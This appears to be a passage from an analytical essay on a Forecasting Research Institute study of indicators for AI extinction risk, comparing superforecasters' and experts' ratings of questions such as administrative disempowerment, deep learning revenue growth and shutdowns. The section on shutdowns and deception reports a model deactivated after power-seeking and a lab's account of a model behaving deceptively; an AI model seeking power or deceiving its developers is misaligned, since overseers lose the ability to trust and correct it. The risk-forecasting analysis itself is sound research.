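The percentages from the trees study and the 2023 debate aren't directly comparable because the two used different definitions. The trees study asked whether AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people at any time before 2100. The 2023 debate was about extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. A permanent collapse to 500,000 people would therefore count only in the 2023 debate, while a fall to 4,000 followed by a recovery would count only in the trees study.

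This study also mostly reports means, whereas the 2023 study mostly reported medians, and a single extreme answer can dominate the mean in a group of eight. In the main survey, the mean starting estimate was 0.25% for the superforecasters and 16.8% for the experts. The superforecasters' mean had risen to 0.94% by the time of the combinations survey, partly because two of them had roughly quadrupled their estimates, one from 1% to 4.2% and the other from 0.1% to 0.4%. FRI suggests that either recent events or thinking through the scenarios may have been responsible.

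### The highest-ranked indicators

The table shows the superforecasters' six highest-ranked questions, followed by the experts' two highest-ranked. "Multiple" is the average factor by which a yes would change a person's estimate of extinction risk, and "% of max" is the question's value of information as a percentage of the maximum.

| Indicator | Superforecasters: chance | Multiple | % of max | Experts: chance | Multiple | % of max |
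|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 1 million, ineffective response (2050) | 6% | 23.2 | 6.34% | not asked | | |
| Administrative disempowerment (2030) | 16% | 13.4 | 3.55% | 37% | 1.9 | 1.26% |
| Deep learning revenue doubles every two years (2030) | 33% | 2.5 | 1.68% | 17% | 1.2 | 0.64% |
| Shutdown after power-seeking (2050) | 38% | 2.4 | 1.59% | 54% | 1.4 | 3.00% |
| Extinction-level pathogens feasible (2030) | 39% | 1.9 | 1.37% | 25% | 0.8 | 0.18% |
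| Deceptive AI (2030) | 32% | 3.2 | 0.98% | 66% | 1.1 | 0.85% |
| High AI spending, alignment hard, little political attention (2070) | 38% | 1.3 | 0.54% | 19% | 4.2 | 10.19% |
| No aligned AGI (2070) | 34% | 0.8 | 0.37% | 46% | 1.5 | 14.71% |

The top two scores each depend on one person. For administrative disempowerment, one superforecaster gave the event a 0.5% chance and would raise their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. That response scores 25% of that person's maximum. The other seven estimates wouldn't change on average, and three wouldn't change at all. Without that forecaster, the question's score would fall from 3.55% to about 0.5%.

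The multiple of 13.4 is misleading for the same reason. The group's mean estimate after a yes would be roughly 1.5%, because the outlier's 10% adds only 1.25 points to an average of eight people. Multiplying the mean starting estimate of 0.25% by 13.4 gives about 3.4% instead.

McCaslin and colleagues defend keeping such answers because, they argue, an outlier in a small group may represent a real faction in a larger population. That's possible, but two months earlier the same person had rated the same question at 1.8% of the maximum, in a forecast that took about a minute. Across the 2030 questions, the correlation between these quick ratings and the later ones, which took about 20 minutes each, was 0.03. None of the differences between questions was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

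### Comparison with popular questions

To test whether the interviews were worthwhile, FRI asked the same superforecasters to rate ten popular AI questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold. Nine of the 13 fully rated interview questions scored higher than all ten. Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative, with a p-value of 0.025. (If the two kinds of question were equally informative, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in 40.) Among questions resolving later, the interview questions were eleven times as informative, but the evidence was weak, with a p-value of 0.10.

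The factor of nine would fall to about six without the one extreme answer on administrative disempowerment. FRI also chose most of the interview questions because they did well in a first round of ratings, whereas it chose the platform questions for their popularity. This difference could seriously bias the comparison, but it can't have helped the interview questions much for 2030, because the first round predicted the later ratings for that year poorly.

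I would be surprised if the most popular questions were also the most informative, since people often choose questions because they're fun. Two of the ten popular questions, on whether a language model would beat a top chess player and whether AI would make a full-length film, scored zero. The interview questions for 2030 did better but still averaged only 1.2% of the maximum. The method therefore found better questions, but none that the skeptics as a group expected to be decisive.

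### Administrative disempowerment before 2030

This question resolves yes if AI systems are responsible for any one of the following in a single country:

- keeping at least 1% of the population from a significant part of their money for a year, or freezing domestic assets worth 0.5% of GDP for as long
- preventing at least 5% of voting-age citizens in a liberal democracy from taking part in a national election
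- restricting the movement of more than 3% of residents for three months
- restricting more than 10% of the population's access to the internet, or to legal parts of it, for three months
- legally restricting more than 5% of citizens' access to certain housing or jobs for a year

The interviewee had wanted the indicator to require significant harm and an inadequate response, but the criteria require neither. They also don't require the AI to defy anyone, so a government that used AI to enforce its own travel ban could satisfy them.

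Ordinary practice also comes close to some of the thresholds. FRI mentions that British banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts in 2019/20 over possible financial crime, which would be about 1.2% of the population if each account belonged to a different person. If AI made those decisions and the freezes lasted a year, routine fraud control could resolve the question.

Australia is a harder case. Since December 2025 it has barred children under 16, nearly a fifth of its population, from holding accounts on major social media platforms, and some platforms use AI to estimate users' ages. On a very literal reading, AI is restricting more than 10% of a population's access to part of the internet. But parliament made the rule, and many of the children were too young to have accounts anyway, so it would be a stretch to attribute the restriction to AI, and the question looks **open**.

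Outside the study, the community forecast on Metaculus' question *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* was 7.9% in January 2025, based on predictions from only 16 people.

### Deep learning revenue

This indicator is met if at least one of four market research firms reports that revenue from deep learning (the technique behind modern AI systems) at least doubled over each two-year period between 2023 and 2030.

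Doubling in two years means growing by about 41% a year. Revenue must be at least twice its 2023 level in 2025, four times that level in 2027 and eight times in 2029. Steady growth at the minimum rate would bring it to 11.3 times the 2023 level by 2030.

AI companies have been growing much faster than that. According to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, AI labs' revenue has been tripling every year, which is a factor of nine in two years. Sherwood News reported in *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026) that OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (September 2026) that it is now close to $70 billion. If so, OpenAI's revenue has grown as much in about two years as the indicator requires in seven.

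These OpenAI figures are unaudited, and annualized revenue usually means a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. The $70 billion is especially uncertain, because a report in August had put the figure at just over $40 billion. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, publishes regular accounts, although its quarterly results are also unaudited. Fortune reported in August 2026 that Nvidia's quarterly revenue had reached $96.2 billion, up 106% in a year.

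These numbers suggest that the industry is well ahead of the required path, but they aren't conclusive. The research firms use their own definitions of deep learning revenue, and data from two large companies isn't enough to show what the whole market is doing.

Fast growth now could even make the question less likely to resolve yes. If revenue rose fiftyfold between 2023 and 2028 and then by only 80% over the next two years, it would reach 90 times its 2023 level, far more than doubling every two years would produce. The question would still resolve no, because revenue had not doubled in the last two-year period. That may be one reason why Metaculus' *Between 2023 and 2030, will revenue from deep learning double every two years?* (2024) showed only a 40% chance in September 2025, from 29 forecasters. The question is **open**.

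The superforecasters' interest in revenue fits their answers about investment in the 2023 study. But in the earlier one-minute round, everyone who rated this question scored it at exactly zero. They may have needed more time to see the connection with extinction risk, or the later score may be mostly noise.

### Shutdowns and deception

The power-seeking question is nearly the same as the one from the 2023 study, but it runs to 2050 instead of 2030, and the system must have cost at least $5 million instead of $10 million. It may be the best of the superforecasters' indicators because its score doesn't depend on a single person. When FRI repeatedly resampled the group, this question beat the others 87% of the time, the highest rate in its set.

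On average, the superforecasters gave a 38% chance of a shutdown by 2050, while the median skeptic had given a 5% chance of one by 2030. Many of the superforecasters apparently expected a shutdown eventually. Any shutdown that meets the 2030 indicator also meets the 2050 one, so OpenAI's deactivation of a model in July 2026 makes the 2050 indicator **arguably met** too. A shutdown in 2026 should presumably worry someone who expected slow progress more than one in 2049 would, but either would resolve the question the same way.

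The deception question is easier to satisfy than its 2023 counterpart, which required sustained deception of human experts. It's enough for a top lab to report publicly that one of its most advanced systems behaved deceptively. OpenAI's account of GPT-6.1 Astra seems to meet that standard, so this indicator is also at least **arguably met**. On average, the superforecasters said a yes would raise their estimates of extinction risk by a factor of 3.2. They may have had something worse in mind, since the other two ways to get a yes involve an unintended action that causes damage or prompts an official inquiry.

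### Whose doubts the questions test

In both studies, the superforecasters gave the most weight to whether mass deaths would occur and people would fail to prevent them from happening again. In both, they also cared about whether a technology capable of killing everyone would become available, which mattered little to the worried experts. Questions about alignment mattered little to the superforecasters in either study. Because the same people answered both surveys, the agreement shows that their views were fairly consistent, at least on these broad themes, but not that other superforecasters share them.

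The worried experts look less consistent. In the 2023 study, the concerned group's median estimate fell after two escalating disasters, apparently because its members expected people to respond. In the trees study, administrative disempowerment nearly doubled the experts' estimates. When a commenter asked why a warning wouldn't reduce the risk, the Forecasting Research Institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question. It also suggested that people might respond less strongly to this kind of harm or find it harder to recover from.

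Most of the interview questions seem to test the experts' picture of how AI becomes dangerous. Thirteen of the 21 experts put the risk above 10%, and FRI usually asked them to describe a path of rising danger. For someone who already expects AGI, "no aligned AGI by 2070" means people have built AGI and can't control it. The same outcome made the superforecasters slightly less worried on average, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest they may have pictured a world with no AGI at all. A yes would therefore reassure the superforecasters and alarm the experts, but neither group would learn why they disagreed.

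The question about a million deaths directly tests the skeptics' belief that people will respond effectively once AI does serious harm, but it may not resolve for decades. The experts found the questions for 2050 and 2070 far more informative, with an average score of 5.9% of the maximum, compared with 0.63% for the 2030 questions.

Only three of the 24 interviewees were superforecasters. A tree built from the skeptics' reasons for doubt would probably include different events, such as a finding that even isolated populations could not survive an engineered pandemic.
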